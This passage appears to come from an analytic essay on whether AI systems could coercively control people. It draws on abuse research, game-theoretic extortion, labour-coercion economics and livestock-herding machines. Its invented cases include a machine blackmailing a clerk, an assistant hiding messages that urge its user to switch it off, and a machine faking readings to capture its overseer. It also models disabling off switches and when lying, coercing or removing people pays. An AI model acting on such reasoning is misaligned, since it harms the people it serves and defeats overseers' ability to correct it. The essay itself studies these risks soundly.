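A machine also needs a *model of what the person values and fears*, although this can be crude. A system with records of thousands of people can learn that paying them late changes their behaviour and sending them rude letters doesn't, without representing hunger or debt. It could then fit the method to one person by trial and error, which is how the abusers Stark describes learn. A machine would need understanding to find the right threat at the first attempt against someone it knows little about.

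The machine uses *monitoring* to check whether the person has complied. This requires sensors or records, but not understanding. In *Development and Validation of a Coercive Control Measure for Intimate Partner Violence*, Dutton, Goodman and Schmidt (2005) found that scores on their coercion scale were related to demands, surveillance and violence.

A simple model shows why monitoring matters. Suppose complying costs a person K. If she refuses, she suffers a penalty P with probability h, and if she complies, she suffers it anyway with probability f, because the machine makes mistakes. She does better by complying than by refusing only if

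(h − f)P > K

Let K be 6 and P be 20 (all the numbers are invented). If the machine punishes 80 per cent of refusals and 10 per cent of compliance, the left side is 14, which is more than K, so she complies. If poor monitoring changes those figures to 50 and 30 per cent, the left side falls to 4 and she refuses. Doubling the penalty to 40 raises it to 8, and she complies again. A machine with poor information can therefore still get compliance by being harsher, but it then also punishes obedient people more.

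The penalty comes from the machine's *leverage*, its power to cause a loss that the person can't prevent. Leverage depends on what the machine controls, not on what happens inside it. A machine can be highly intelligent and still have no leverage, while even a very simple program has it if its designers give it control of someone's income.

Leverage affects a person's choices only through *credible conditional penalties*. She must expect that refusing will bring the penalty and that complying will avoid it. A machine can teach her this by repetition, without sending a message or understanding how she learns. To threaten her in advance, it must convey the condition, usually in language.

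Intention matters most for this requirement. Researchers on partner abuse commonly treat the abuser's intention as part of coercive control, and Anderson's remark about agents applies here too. As with the tractor beside the gate, a practical test is whether the machine would stop imposing the penalty if the penalty no longer changed anyone's behaviour. If so, the penalty is there because it produces compliance, although a machine acting only from trained habit may not intend this.

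*Power over alternatives* stops her from leaving. In the first version of the example, she loses 8 on average by complying (6 from the compliance itself and 2 from mistaken penalties) and 16 by refusing. If she would lose only 5 by leaving, she leaves. To keep her complying with the same demand, the machine has to raise that loss above 8. This helps to explain why isolation is so important in human cases. The definition adopted by the British Home Office in 2013, quoted by Stark and Hester, includes cutting people off from support and depriving them of what they need for "independence, resistance and escape". A machine can learn to cut off alternatives by optimisation alone, or it may happen to be the only provider of something essential.

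The pattern also needs *persistence over time*. The machine only has to keep running and have some record of the person, so one that forgets each conversation could still sustain the pattern if a database stored that record.

To count as coercive control, power over alternatives has to include the power to stop people from effectively challenging the controller. Otherwise a tax office would seem to meet all seven requirements. It has a permanent stake in compliance, knows what people fear, monitors incomes and fines those who don't pay, and few people can escape it by moving abroad. Pettit's notion of arbitrary power helps distinguish this from coercive control, because a taxpayer can usually appeal to a court, vote for a different government and talk freely to other taxpayers.

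### Earned trust and captured oversight

The model above assumes that we can see who is complying and why. This can be difficult with an override, because a farmer who trusts the machine and one it has captured both leave the switch alone. Clark adds a more formal test, based on a causal diagram, to tell them apart.

In the diagram, the machine's policy determines its conduct, and its conduct determines what the farmer observes. She uses her observations to decide whether to intervene, and her decision affects the machine's score. There may also be a direct link from the policy to her observations, which would let the machine change what she sees without changing its conduct, for example by sending her false readings.

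One existing test is whether the machine has an incentive to influence what she observes. Clark points out that this can't separate trust from capture, because a machine that behaves well also influences what she observes. His own test is whether the machine's best possible result would get worse if something kept her observations truthful. Her inaction is trust if the result would not get worse, but if it would, the machine benefits from directly influencing what she observes, and its control over her is capture.

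In the paddock example without the harm charge, the farmer's switch made feed a better choice for the machine than electric cues. Suppose the machine loses no points for false readings and they always fool her. It can then use cues, report a calm herd and score 93. With truthful readings, its best option is feed, which scores 80, so deceiving her gains it 13 points. If feed and waiting were its only options, it would score 80 whether its readings were true or false, and she would leave it alone because she had nothing to object to.

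The diagram doesn't detect threats. Suppose the machine tells the farmer, truthfully, that it will open the gates if she goes near the switch. Her information is already accurate, so keeping it accurate wouldn't change what she does, and the test would classify her inaction as trust. Clark's verbal definition covers this case, because the machine has made her options worse. To detect coercion, one also has to ask whether she would leave the switch alone if the machine couldn't penalise her for using it.

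Clark acknowledges other limits. The diagram can represent a channel for deception, but investigators have to find out separately whether the channel exists and whether the machine would benefit from using it. The distinction between informed trust and capture also depends on the overseer being able to judge the machine's conduct. If the machine becomes too complicated for her to evaluate, she can't give informed trust, and under Clark's criterion any decline in her willingness to intervene would count as capture, even if the machine had never deceived her.

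Frankfurt imagined someone who is ready to step in if another person makes the wrong choice, but who never has to. His presence doesn't reduce the other person's responsibility, so one might ask why an override that nobody uses should count as lost. Clark answers that it depends on whose reasons keep the overseer from using it. If the reasons are her own, she still has the power to override the machine, but if the machine arranged for her not to act, she has lost that power.

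Clark also notes that Pettit's objection to arbitrary power applies in the other direction, since people who can switch a machine off at any time and for any reason have that power over it. This would matter if machines' freedom ever counted, a question Clark sets aside.

### Four cases

These four cases are invented. In the first, an electric fence shocks any cow that touches it. In the second, a purchasing system needs a clerk to approve one late order, and threatens to tell his manager about an illness he has kept secret if he refuses. In the third, a benefits system scores points for keeping spending down, and has learned to delay payments to people who appeal its decisions. In the fourth, a household assistant scores points for being used, and hides messages sent by its user's sister because they advise the user to switch it off.

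| Requirement | Least it needs | Fence | Blackmail | Benefits system | Household assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting stake | Optimisation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model of values and fears | Optimisation, or understanding in new situations | No | Yes | Crude | Crude |
| Monitoring | Sensors or records | Contact only | One reply | Yes | Yes |
| Leverage | A position of power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
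| Credible conditional penalties | Optimisation, or intention on the stricter accounts | Yes | Yes | If claimants notice | No |
| Power over alternatives | Optimisation | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Persistence | Continued operation and records | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The fence penalises crossing more reliably than most people could, but it has no score that depends on where the cattle go. Any coercion here is the farmer's, if cattle can be coerced at all. A collar system that adjusted its cues to each animal to keep its score high would meet more of the requirements.

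The blackmail message meets Nozick's conditions if the clerk approves the order partly to keep his secret. He could expect his illness to remain private, and arguably has a right to that, so the message is a threat on both baselines. If he had instead padded an expense claim, and company rules required the system to report it, he could expect to be reported, and silence would look like an offer. Anderson would also find this version less important, because the clerk created his own weakness.

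The benefits system comes closest to coercive control. Claimants are entitled to prompt payment, so a delay leaves them worse off relative to a moral baseline, and those with no other income can't leave the system. But the delays coerce people only once they notice that appealing leads to delays. Until then, the delays punish claimants who appeal without deterring anyone else.

It also matters why the delays happen. They may be a side effect of appeals taking longer to process, in which case they would continue even if they influenced nobody. If the system would drop the delays once they stopped discouraging appeals, they are a means of reducing resistance, even if nobody designed them for that purpose. Investigators could test whether the delays deter people by paying a random group of appellants on time and seeing whether they appeal more often. But to learn whether the deterrence explains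 the delays, they would have to retrain the system so that appeals no longer affected its score, and check whether the delays stopped.

This system still controls only one part of people's lives, while the abusers Stark describes regulate food, clothes, friends and sleep. The resemblance would be much stronger if the system also cut people's payments when they made unapproved purchases or had visits from relatives.

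The household assistant controls the user without coercing her. It isolates her, as an abusive partner might, but it doesn't make any choice she knows about worse for her. It goes further than the companion apps that delayed people's goodbyes, because it interferes with her other relationships. Clark's test would count her failure to switch it off as capture if delivering the messages accurately would lower the assistant's score.

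A defender might say that the filter spares her distressing family arguments. Under section 76, a human being who used this defence would need to have believed it, and the filtering would have to be reasonable in all the circumstances. The defence would be hard to maintain while hiding the filter from her. The assistant would meet the missing requirement if it also turned down the heating whenever she rang her sister and she came to expect it.

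### When a threat becomes control, and when removal ends it

The blackmail message is a clear case of coercion, but it isn't coercive control. Once the clerk has approved the order, the purchasing system needs nothing more from him. He can talk to his colleagues, look for another job and refuse the next order he dislikes.

If the system threatens him with the same secret every week, it has a stake in his continued compliance, and each demand reminds him of the penalty. If it then starts checking his messages for signs that he is seeking advice, and blocks his application for a transfer, it meets all seven requirements. Each step may look minor by itself, so an inspector who examined every message separately could miss the pattern, as the police did when they treated the fiftieth assault as if it were the first.

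Removal, by contrast, ends the relation that coercive control depends on. If the system gets the clerk dismissed, he can no longer refuse its orders, but he can't approve them either, so surveillance and threats against him no longer serve a purpose. Even on Anderson's broad account, under which killing someone can be coercive, the person killed can't be controlled afterwards.

Coercive control suits a machine that still needs people. If people help the machine more than their ability to override it hinders it, the machine would be worse off removing them, but it could still have a reason to control them. A self-sufficient machine has less to gain from years of monitoring and threats, so it might remove or ignore people who resisted it.

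Removing only some of a person's powers to resist is different, because it can leave the coercive relation in place. An abuser who takes his partner's phone removes one way of getting help and makes his later threats more effective. A machine can also remove one person to coerce others. If the purchasing system had the clerk dismissed, it would no longer control him, but it would begin to control his successor if it made sure she knew why he was dismissed.

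## Whether coercion pays better than bargaining or deference

A machine that can coerce people has a reason to do so only if threatening them would gain it more than bargaining with them or deferring to them. Game theorists and economists have worked out when this is true, mostly with human coercers in mind, and experimenters have tested some of their predictions on people.

### Letting a person press the switch

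*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for a person, but which isn't sure what that is. When considering an action, it has three choices. It can go ahead without asking her, which includes disabling its off switch or bypassing her in any other way. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell her its plan and wait, leaving her free to stop it.

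Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4 (invented numbers). Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot gains by leaving her able to stop it, because her decision reflects information it lacks.

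Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot trying to do what a person wants never loses by asking her before it acts, provided she judges perfectly. It gains by asking whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, but not once it is certain. If it is sure the action is worth +10 and expects her to stop it wrongly one time in ten, asking is worth 9 on average and going ahead is worth 10.

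Most cases fall somewhere between these two. If the robot gives the good result a probability of 0.9, going ahead is worth 7 and asking a perfect judge is worth 9. But if she is as likely to reject a good action as to approve a bad one, the robot does better to bypass her once she is wrong more than about 18 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

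Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because uncertainty makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn what is good for the person only from her use of the switch. If it had another source of this information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

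The most important assumption is that the robot's aim is the person's good. The paddock machine scores points for keeping cattle in, so the farmer's hatred of electric collars gives it no useful information. Her switch is much like a lightning strike to the machine, since both stop it for reasons unrelated to its score. In the model, a robot that treats the switch this way never gains by asking.

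A robot that benefits from a person's judgement has a reason not to threaten her, since fear might lead her to allow a bad action. But this protects only people whose judgement is useful to the robot.

### Extortion in a repeated game

Game theorists usually study conflict between parties who want different things, and their standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they score 3 each, and if both defect, they score 1 each. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, cooperating can score higher, because each player can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds.

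In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player can also use repetition to take an unfair share. The player cooperates with a probability that depends only on the result of the last round. With the right probabilities, the player's average gain above 1 (the score for mutual defection) is a fixed multiple of the partner's, whatever the partner does. This multiple is called the extortion factor.

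The following probabilities give a factor of 3.

| Result of the last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 69% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 54% |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0% |
| Both defected | 0% |

The extorter defects in the first round. If the partner always defects, the extorter never cooperates and both score 1 per round. If the partner always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in about 64 per cent of rounds. The partner scores 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1.91, while the extorter averages 3.73. The partner can't do better than 1.91 against this strategy, so a partner who cares only about her own score should give in.

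The extorter never states a threat, but the partner learns from experience that she loses points when she withholds cooperation. Whether this counts as coercion depends on the baseline. The extorter is offering her 0.91 points a round more than she would get from mutual defection, but taking 1.09 from what she would get from fair cooperation.

The strategy has weaknesses. Two such extorters never cooperate with each other, so they score 1 each. A partner who realises that the extorter can change its strategy may also refuse to cooperate until it does. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) states that extortion succeeds in theory only if the extorter keeps to its strategy or changes it more slowly than its partners do. Here the player that adapts loses out, whereas in Harris's grid experiments the AI agent had the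 advantage because it adapted to a human agent that didn't change.

### People against extorting programs

Hilbe and colleagues tested whether people give in as the theory predicts. They recruited 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg, who each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. Two programs were extortionate. The other two were generous, meaning that they sometimes cooperated after a partner defected and weren't designed to score more than the partner. The students didn't know that they were playing against a program or how long the game would last. They earned 10 euro cents per point.

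Each extortionate program earned more than the students who played against it, but less than the generous programs did. The stronger extorter made about 19 cents a round, compared with about 24 cents for the strongly generous program. The extorter would have made around twice as much from fully cooperative partners. Students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds with the extorters and in 68 per cent with the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those who faced an extorter did not cooperate at all.

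A student who cooperated 10 per cent less often with the stronger extorter lost about 1.1 cents a round and reduced the extorter's earnings by 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students had needed more time, and that they might tolerate unfairness from a machine that they would resent in a person. They divided 256 students at Zhejiang University into eight groups of 32. The groups played 60 or 500 rounds against the stronger extorter or the strongly generous program, and half the groups knew their opponent was a program.

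| Study | Rounds | Students knew they faced a program | More profitable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbe and colleagues | 60 | No | Generous |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | No | Generous |
| Wang and colleagues | 500 | No | Generous |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | Yes | No clear difference |
| Wang and colleagues | 500 | Yes | Extortionate |

Extortion paid better only when the students knew they faced a program and had 500 rounds to learn how it played. The extorter then averaged 2.94 points a round, 30 per cent more than the generous program's 2.26. Students cooperated with the extorter in 56 per cent of the first hundred rounds and 76 per cent of the last hundred. When students had 500 rounds but didn't know they faced a program, they cooperated with the extorter less and less.

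This result is worrying for people who deal openly with a machine for years, because extortion worked under those conditions. It is less convincing as evidence that extortion is the best strategy. The extorter's average was slightly below the 3 points that steady cooperation would have given each side, and it exceeded 3 only late in the game. The generous program did badly partly because students took advantage of it, defecting in about a third of rounds. Neither study included a program that copied its partner's last move, which might have done better than both.

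The students couldn't leave the game either. Wang and colleagues remark that people facing such a strategy can't avoid extortion unless they can leave.

### What makes extortion more or less profitable

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) studied people who choose to extort in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*. Their participants tried to extort, but succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In other games, cooperation broke down.

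Unequal power helps the extorter. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than their partners, and partners could be replaced. Powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents, against 22.1 for those who didn't, and the extorters' partners earned 16.1 instead of 22.1. The experimenters identified extorters by how they had played, so part of the difference may reflect which partners they happened to get.

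Whether extortion pays also depends on what players are rewarded for. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less from the game itself than generous ones did, and came out ahead only after the experimenters added a 10 euro bonus for outdoing the other player. A machine rewarded for beating others could therefore have a reason to extort even where extortion lowers everyone's income, including its owner's.

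Owners might approve of a machine that coerces others on their behalf. The participants in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* voted for representatives who contributed less than other groups' representatives and pushed those representatives to make up the difference. However, *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* shows mathematically that an extorter finds it harder to secure a fixed advantage as the number of opponents grows.

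### Programs that learn to extort

The programs in these experiments followed rules that people had written. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu and colleagues built an agent called M-FOS that learned to extort on its own.

M-FOS plays against another program that is also learning. It treats each long series of rounds as a single move in a larger game. Before each series, it takes both players' current behaviour as input and chooses its own strategy for the series. Ordinary trial-and-error learning improves these choices, using the total it collects as the reward. It can therefore accept a poor result now if that changes how the other program plays later. It needs no model of how the other program learns.

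*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS scored higher against every opponent than it would have through mutual cooperation, and rediscovered Press and Dyson's extortion. Once its opponent was cooperating reliably, M-FOS alternated between extorting it and defecting outright. But when two copies of M-FOS played each other, they settled into something close to tit-for-tat, in which each player repeats the other's last move.

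Later researchers got similar results with other methods. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) compared methods for influencing opponents, and all of them produced extortion-like strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) fitted Press and Dyson's formula to the strategies its agents had learned. The formula matched those strategies well but didn't match random ones.

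Nobody told these agents to extort, so their behaviour is good evidence that an optimiser can find coercion by seeking a high score against an opponent that adapts. But the opponents were easy to exploit, because they changed their play in whatever direction raised their own score, had no sense of fairness and couldn't leave. M-FOS also learned by repeating whole relationships many times. A machine couldn't do that with one person, but a company's machine could come close by dealing with millions of similar customers.

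### When force pays an employer

For a victim who can leave, the best evidence comes from the economics of forced labour. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) note that for much of history most labour transactions relied on force or the threat of it. In their model, an employer can spend money on "guns" to make refusing his offer worse for a worker, which lets him offer her less.

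Force is most useful to an employer who wants a lot of effort. Suppose he pays his worker only when a job succeeds, and spending 3 on guns lets him cut that payment by 4 (the numbers are again invented). If she works hard and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the guns save him 3.6 on average, which is more than they cost. If she works lightly and succeeds half the time, they save him only 2, which is less than they cost.

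Suppose each success is worth 20 to him. Without guns, his payment has to cover what she could earn elsewhere, plus 8 if she works hard or 2 if she works lightly. His average profit depends on her alternatives as follows.

| Employer's choice | She could earn 2 elsewhere | She could earn 10 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Hard work, no force | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Hard work, force | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Light work, no force | 8.0 | 4.0 |
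| Light work, force | 7.0 | 3.0 |

When the worker has poor alternatives, the employer does best by forcing her to work hard. When she has good ones, getting hard work from her costs him too much even with force, so he settles for light work, which doesn't justify the expense of force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also conclude, more generally, that better outside options reduce coercion because they reduce the effort employers ask for.

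A coercer may therefore try to worsen the alternatives of the people it coerces. In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, Dippel, Greif and Trefler study 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from 1838, when slaves were emancipated, to 1913. In their model, plantation owners lobby the government to evict and imprison people who farm land without title, because small farms give workers an alternative to plantation work. A machine that employed people could similarly gain from cutting off their other sources of income, long before it threatened any of the workers.

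Good alternatives also affect who gets coerced. Blattman (2010), in *The economics of child soldiering*, describes his research with Bernd Beber on why some rebel groups coerce recruits and others reward them. They argue that capable people have good options elsewhere and run away if coerced, so rebels can threaten or trick only the less able into fighting.

The model doesn't give a simple forecast for an economy full of machines. When workers are scarce, their output sells for more, which makes coercion more attractive, but their alternatives also improve, which makes it less attractive. Coercion increases only if the first effect is larger. If machines did most jobs, both effects could reverse. People would have fewer alternatives, but their work might be worth too little to justify coercing them.

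Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that coercion is less viable in industries where workers have to invest in their relationship with one employer, for example by learning skills that only that employer can use. A worker who expects her employer to take the benefit by force has little reason to make that investment.

### Trade under enforceable rights

In this model, coercion always lowers total welfare, so the worker loses more than the employer gains. In principle, they could make an agreement that leaves both better off, but neither may trust the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could solve this problem between people and capable AI systems with goals of their own.

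Under present law, an AI system is property. Its owner can delete or retrain it with the backing of the police and courts, and the system can't own anything or hold anyone to a promise. Salib and Goldstein model the resulting conflict as a prisoner's dilemma with very high stakes. In their model, an attack is any act meant to permanently disempower the other side.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
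|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side scores more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening the machine with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein don't think a right to stay switched on would help much either. It would benefit the machine only by making people worse off, and people would be tempted to withdraw the right before the machine grew stronger.

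They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts can enforce small exchanges, such as a new vaccine in return for some computing time. In the model, each exchange earns each side 3 points. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001 points, slightly more than a successful attack would have brought.

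Some evidence from human societies suggests that trade discourages conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In another study, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had broadly similar abilities, and a machine might become far more capable than its trading partners.

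The arithmetic gives the last exchange as much weight as the first. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later exchanges would generally just mean that more of them were needed, but this is true only of very small discounts. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000 points, so attacking a peaceful partner always pays more. Continued exchange can pay more only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent. They could reply that people and machines would make so many exchanges every day that the discount on each would be tiny.

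Mutual attack also remains stable after the reform. A side that expects an attack scores 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If the whole series of exchanges is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only if a side thinks the chance of an immediate attack is below one half. If the series is worth 5,001, that estimate has to be below about one in a thousand. Enforceable rights make peace possible in this model, but both sides still have to expect it.

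The argument also requires that people continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by buying a service from someone who is worse at it than you are. A lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she gains by paying an accountant 300 dollars, because she can earn 500 dollars in that time. Similarly, a machine short of computer chips might hire people to look after its servers and use the chips for something else. Salib and Goldstein accept that a machine short of energy, which people also need, would have a strong incentive to seize the supply and let people starve.

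Comparative advantage shows that a machine could benefit from human work, but it doesn't show that the machine would pay for it. Plantation owners forced slaves to do work that would have been a poor use of the owners' own time. The model assumes that an attack ends all dealings between the two sides, so it leaves out a machine that wins and then forces people to maintain its servers. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, having somewhere else to go protects workers, and giving the machine rights doesn't provide people with that alternative.

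The rights could even help a machine prepare an attack, since it could gradually buy more computing power with its earnings. Salib and Goldstein would not give a machine the right to copy or improve itself or to keep its affairs private, because these rights could upset the balance that makes trade worthwhile. They also limit the argument to machines of moderate power. A machine that could reliably overpower humanity might not need anything from people or risk anything by attacking them.

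### One technician, several responses

The following invented example shows what has to change for coercion, bargaining or deference to become the machine's best response. A machine depends on a technician whose repairs are worth 20 points to it. She would do them willingly for 12, so hiring her gains the machine 8. If it forces her to work, it gets only the repairs it can check, worth 16, and spends 5 on watching and feeding her, which leaves 11.

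Coercion is better on these figures if we ignore the chance that she gets help and someone shuts the machine down. If a shutdown loses the machine 60 points, paying her is better once that chance is above 5 per cent. If good repairs depend on judgement that the machine can't check, forced work might be worth only 12 points. That leaves 7, so hiring her is better even if she has no chance of getting help.

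A better job elsewhere doesn't necessarily protect her. If it raises her wage to 16, the machine gains only 4 by hiring her, which makes force more attractive. The other job helps her if it also makes escape easier, or if the machine responds by asking for less work.

Deception could be even more profitable. A false story that persuades her to work for 5 gains the machine 15. If she resigns when she finds out, and the machine then gets nothing, it still does better by lying than by hiring her honestly unless the chance of discovery is above 47 per cent. The machine can gain from lying at a much higher risk of discovery than it can from using force, because the penalty for discovery is milder.

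Suppose the machine then acquires a robot that does all the repairs for 6. It gains 14 without her, so it has no reason to hire her or force her to work. She matters to it only if she might switch it off. As with Clark's self-sufficient machine, removing her is worth the risk only if the attempt is very likely to succeed. Otherwise the machine does better to leave her alone. Even if the attempt is very likely to succeed, it should leave her alone if her interventions prevent faults that would harm it more than the interruptions do.

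A machine that deals with many people can use several of these methods at once, much as Blattman's rebels could have paid their capable recruits and threatened the others. Good treatment of its skilled staff would therefore be weak evidence of how it treats people who have nowhere else to go.

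## How machines overcome resistance in animals

Farm animals have few of the protections that make coercion risky or expensive when the target is a person. Farmers already use machines to contain, move and catch them. These machines show which methods work when those resisting have no good alternatives, and how much a machine can do without a goal of its own.

### A fence made of sounds and shocks

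A virtual fence keeps animals inside a boundary that exists only on a map. Each animal wears a collar that works out its position from satellite signals. *Behavioral Adaptations of Nursing Brangus Cows to Virtual Fencing* describes how the collar compares a cow's position, direction and speed with the boundary and plays a tone that rises in pitch as she gets close. If she stops or turns, the tone ends and nothing else happens. If she keeps going, the collar gives her a mild electric pulse.

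The tone means nothing to her at first. After the pulse has followed it a few times, she learns that the tone predicts the pulse and that turning round prevents it, and she increasingly responds to the tone alone. This training is called positive punishment, where "positive" means only that the trainer adds something, in this case a shock. According to *Pre-Exposure to an Electrical Stimulus Primes Associative Pairing*, earlier experience of an electric stimulus prepares heifers to connect the tone with the pulse.

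Ordinary electric tape works in much the same way. It is mainly a psychological barrier, and cattle keep away because they have learned to associate the sight of it with a shock. But cattle can't see a virtual boundary, so they have to walk up to it to find it. The farmer can also move a virtual boundary without moving any posts. *The Effect of Virtual Fencing Stimuli on Stress Responses and Behavior* points out that this lets farmers move a whole flock between areas as well as contain it.

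Withholding the pulse when a cow turns back matters as much as delivering it when she walks on. As in the earlier model of conditional penalties, a machine that makes mistakes has to punish more harshly to get compliance. Suppose positioning errors mean that a cow gets a pulse 80 per cent of the time when she walks on and 20 per cent of the time when she turns back (invented figures). The pulse then has to be about two thirds worse for her than a perfect collar's to have the same effect.

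### What the trials compare

Farmers can already buy such collars, including the Norwegian Nofence and a neckband called eShepherd. Campbell, Lea and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual Fencing Is Comparable to Electric Tape Fencing for Cattle Behavior*, tested eShepherd on 64 young steers in Australia. They kept the steers in groups of eight for four weeks, each group behind either a virtual fence or electric tape. They weighed the animals every week, measured traces of the stress hormone cortisol in their dung, and recorded their activity with leg sensors. They judged the two fences comparable for the animals' behaviour and welfare.

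*Cortisol in Manure from Cattle Enclosed with Nofence Virtual Fencing* likewise found no association between virtual fencing and cortisol. The researchers found no evidence that the collars stressed the cows and concluded that virtual fencing was a reasonable alternative to an electric fence. Cortisol in dung builds up over hours, so it shows lasting stress better than a brief fright.

Trials that compare virtual fencing with electric fencing can show whether a collar is harder on cattle than the fence it replaces, but not how much confinement itself harms them, since every animal is kept in by some kind of fence. *Stress indicators in dairy cows adapting to virtual fencing* describes a trial in which ten cows wore active collars while ten others grazed behind an electric fence. Both groups also had an outer electric fence, so a cow that ignored her collar would still have met a physical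 barrier.

A group average can hide an animal that fails to learn. If four cows each receive one pulse a day and a fifth, which has not learned to avoid the pulses, receives 16, the average is four. The collars in the dairy trial recorded the time and place of every tone and pulse for each cow, and records like these would show which cow was still receiving many pulses.

A falling number of pulses is no evidence that an animal has stopped wanting to get out. A heifer might hear 20 tones on her first day and walk on after ten of them, then hear 20 in her third week and walk on after only one. She has probably learned to obey the tone. If she hears only two tones in her third week, she may have given up on that part of the field. Either way, she receives fewer shocks because the threat of them controls her more completely. This is still a real improvement for her, since a shock hurts and a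 tone doesn't.

### How a sheepdog uses fear

A dog can move sheep without fences or shocks. In *Solving the shepherding problem*, Strömbom, Mann and colleagues (2014) reproduced this in a computer simulation using simple rules.

Each simulated sheep mostly stands and grazes until the shepherd comes within about 65 metres. It then moves away from the shepherd and, slightly more strongly, towards the centre of its nearest neighbours, while avoiding collisions. Real sheep also bunch together when a dog approaches. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained such bunching as selfish, because a predator is less likely to catch an animal in the middle of a group.

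At each step, the shepherd does one of three things:

- If any sheep is within about six metres, it stops.
- If a sheep has strayed too far from the centre of the flock, the shepherd heads for a point just behind the sheep that is furthest out. This is collecting.
- Otherwise it heads for a point behind the whole flock, on the side away from the destination. This is driving.

For a flock of 64, "too far" is more than 32 metres from the centre, and the driving point is 16 metres behind the flock. As the flock moves, sheep at the edges drift away, so the shepherd keeps switching between driving and collecting. This produces the side-to-side weaving familiar from sheepdog trials, although no rule specifies it.

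The method depends on the sheep's own defence. Each sheep makes itself safer by moving towards the others, but this forms a single group that one dog can drive. In simulations with up to 150 sheep, the shepherd always succeeded if each sheep was drawn towards at least 53 per cent of the flock. When each was drawn towards only a few neighbours, larger flocks tended to split and the shepherd rarely succeeded. A modified shepherd that dealt with the nearest 20 sheep at a time brought in a flock of 201 in 56 of 100 runs. In the other runs it usually got stuck between two or more groups.

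Strömbom and colleagues compared the simulation with a trained Kelpie, an Australian working dog, that brought 46 merino sheep to a gate on three separate days. Satellite trackers recorded every animal's position. The dog and the simulated shepherd spent similar shares of their time driving and collecting, and both were most often about ten metres from the centre of the flock. These similarities are encouraging, but they give the simulation only limited support because the researchers had set it to imitate real sheep and had data from only one dog.

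The six-metre rule is an example of restraint that serves the task. The researchers included it because their dog rarely went close to the flock, and going closer would have made the sheep scatter. Strömbom and colleagues note that a predator, by contrast, tries to break up the group and isolate an animal. The same fear can therefore bring sheep together or drive them apart, depending on how the other animal uses it.

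Robots had herded animals before this. Strömbom and colleagues cite a robot sheepdog project that reported automatic control of a flock in 1998. Later programs have moved simulated groups of several thousand with only three shepherds, though simulated animals don't learn to stand their ground. According to *Optimal shepherding and transport of a flock* (2022), few researchers have studied how a shepherd exploits a herd's evasive response. More recent modelling replaces separate rules for each manoeuvre with an aim, which is to keep the herd together while moving it. Three recognisable styles of herding then appear, depending on herd size and the shepherd's speed. This shepherd is much closer to an optimiser than Strömbom's is, because its tactics follow from its aim.

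Drones could do the same work from the air, but animals don't always give way to them. Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, mention a trial of delivery drones in Canberra that ended after nesting ravens attacked them. They also warn that drones monitoring livestock might distress species that evolved to fear attack from above. Herding drones might work by causing this same distress.

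### Catching birds before they can react

Another approach is to arrange the animal's surroundings so that it doesn't resist. The best-known examples are the cattle-handling systems of Temple Grandin, an American animal scientist. Her curved chutes have solid sides, which stop cattle from seeing people, shadows and other things that would make them balk. When cattle walk forward calmly, handlers shout less and use electric prods less often.

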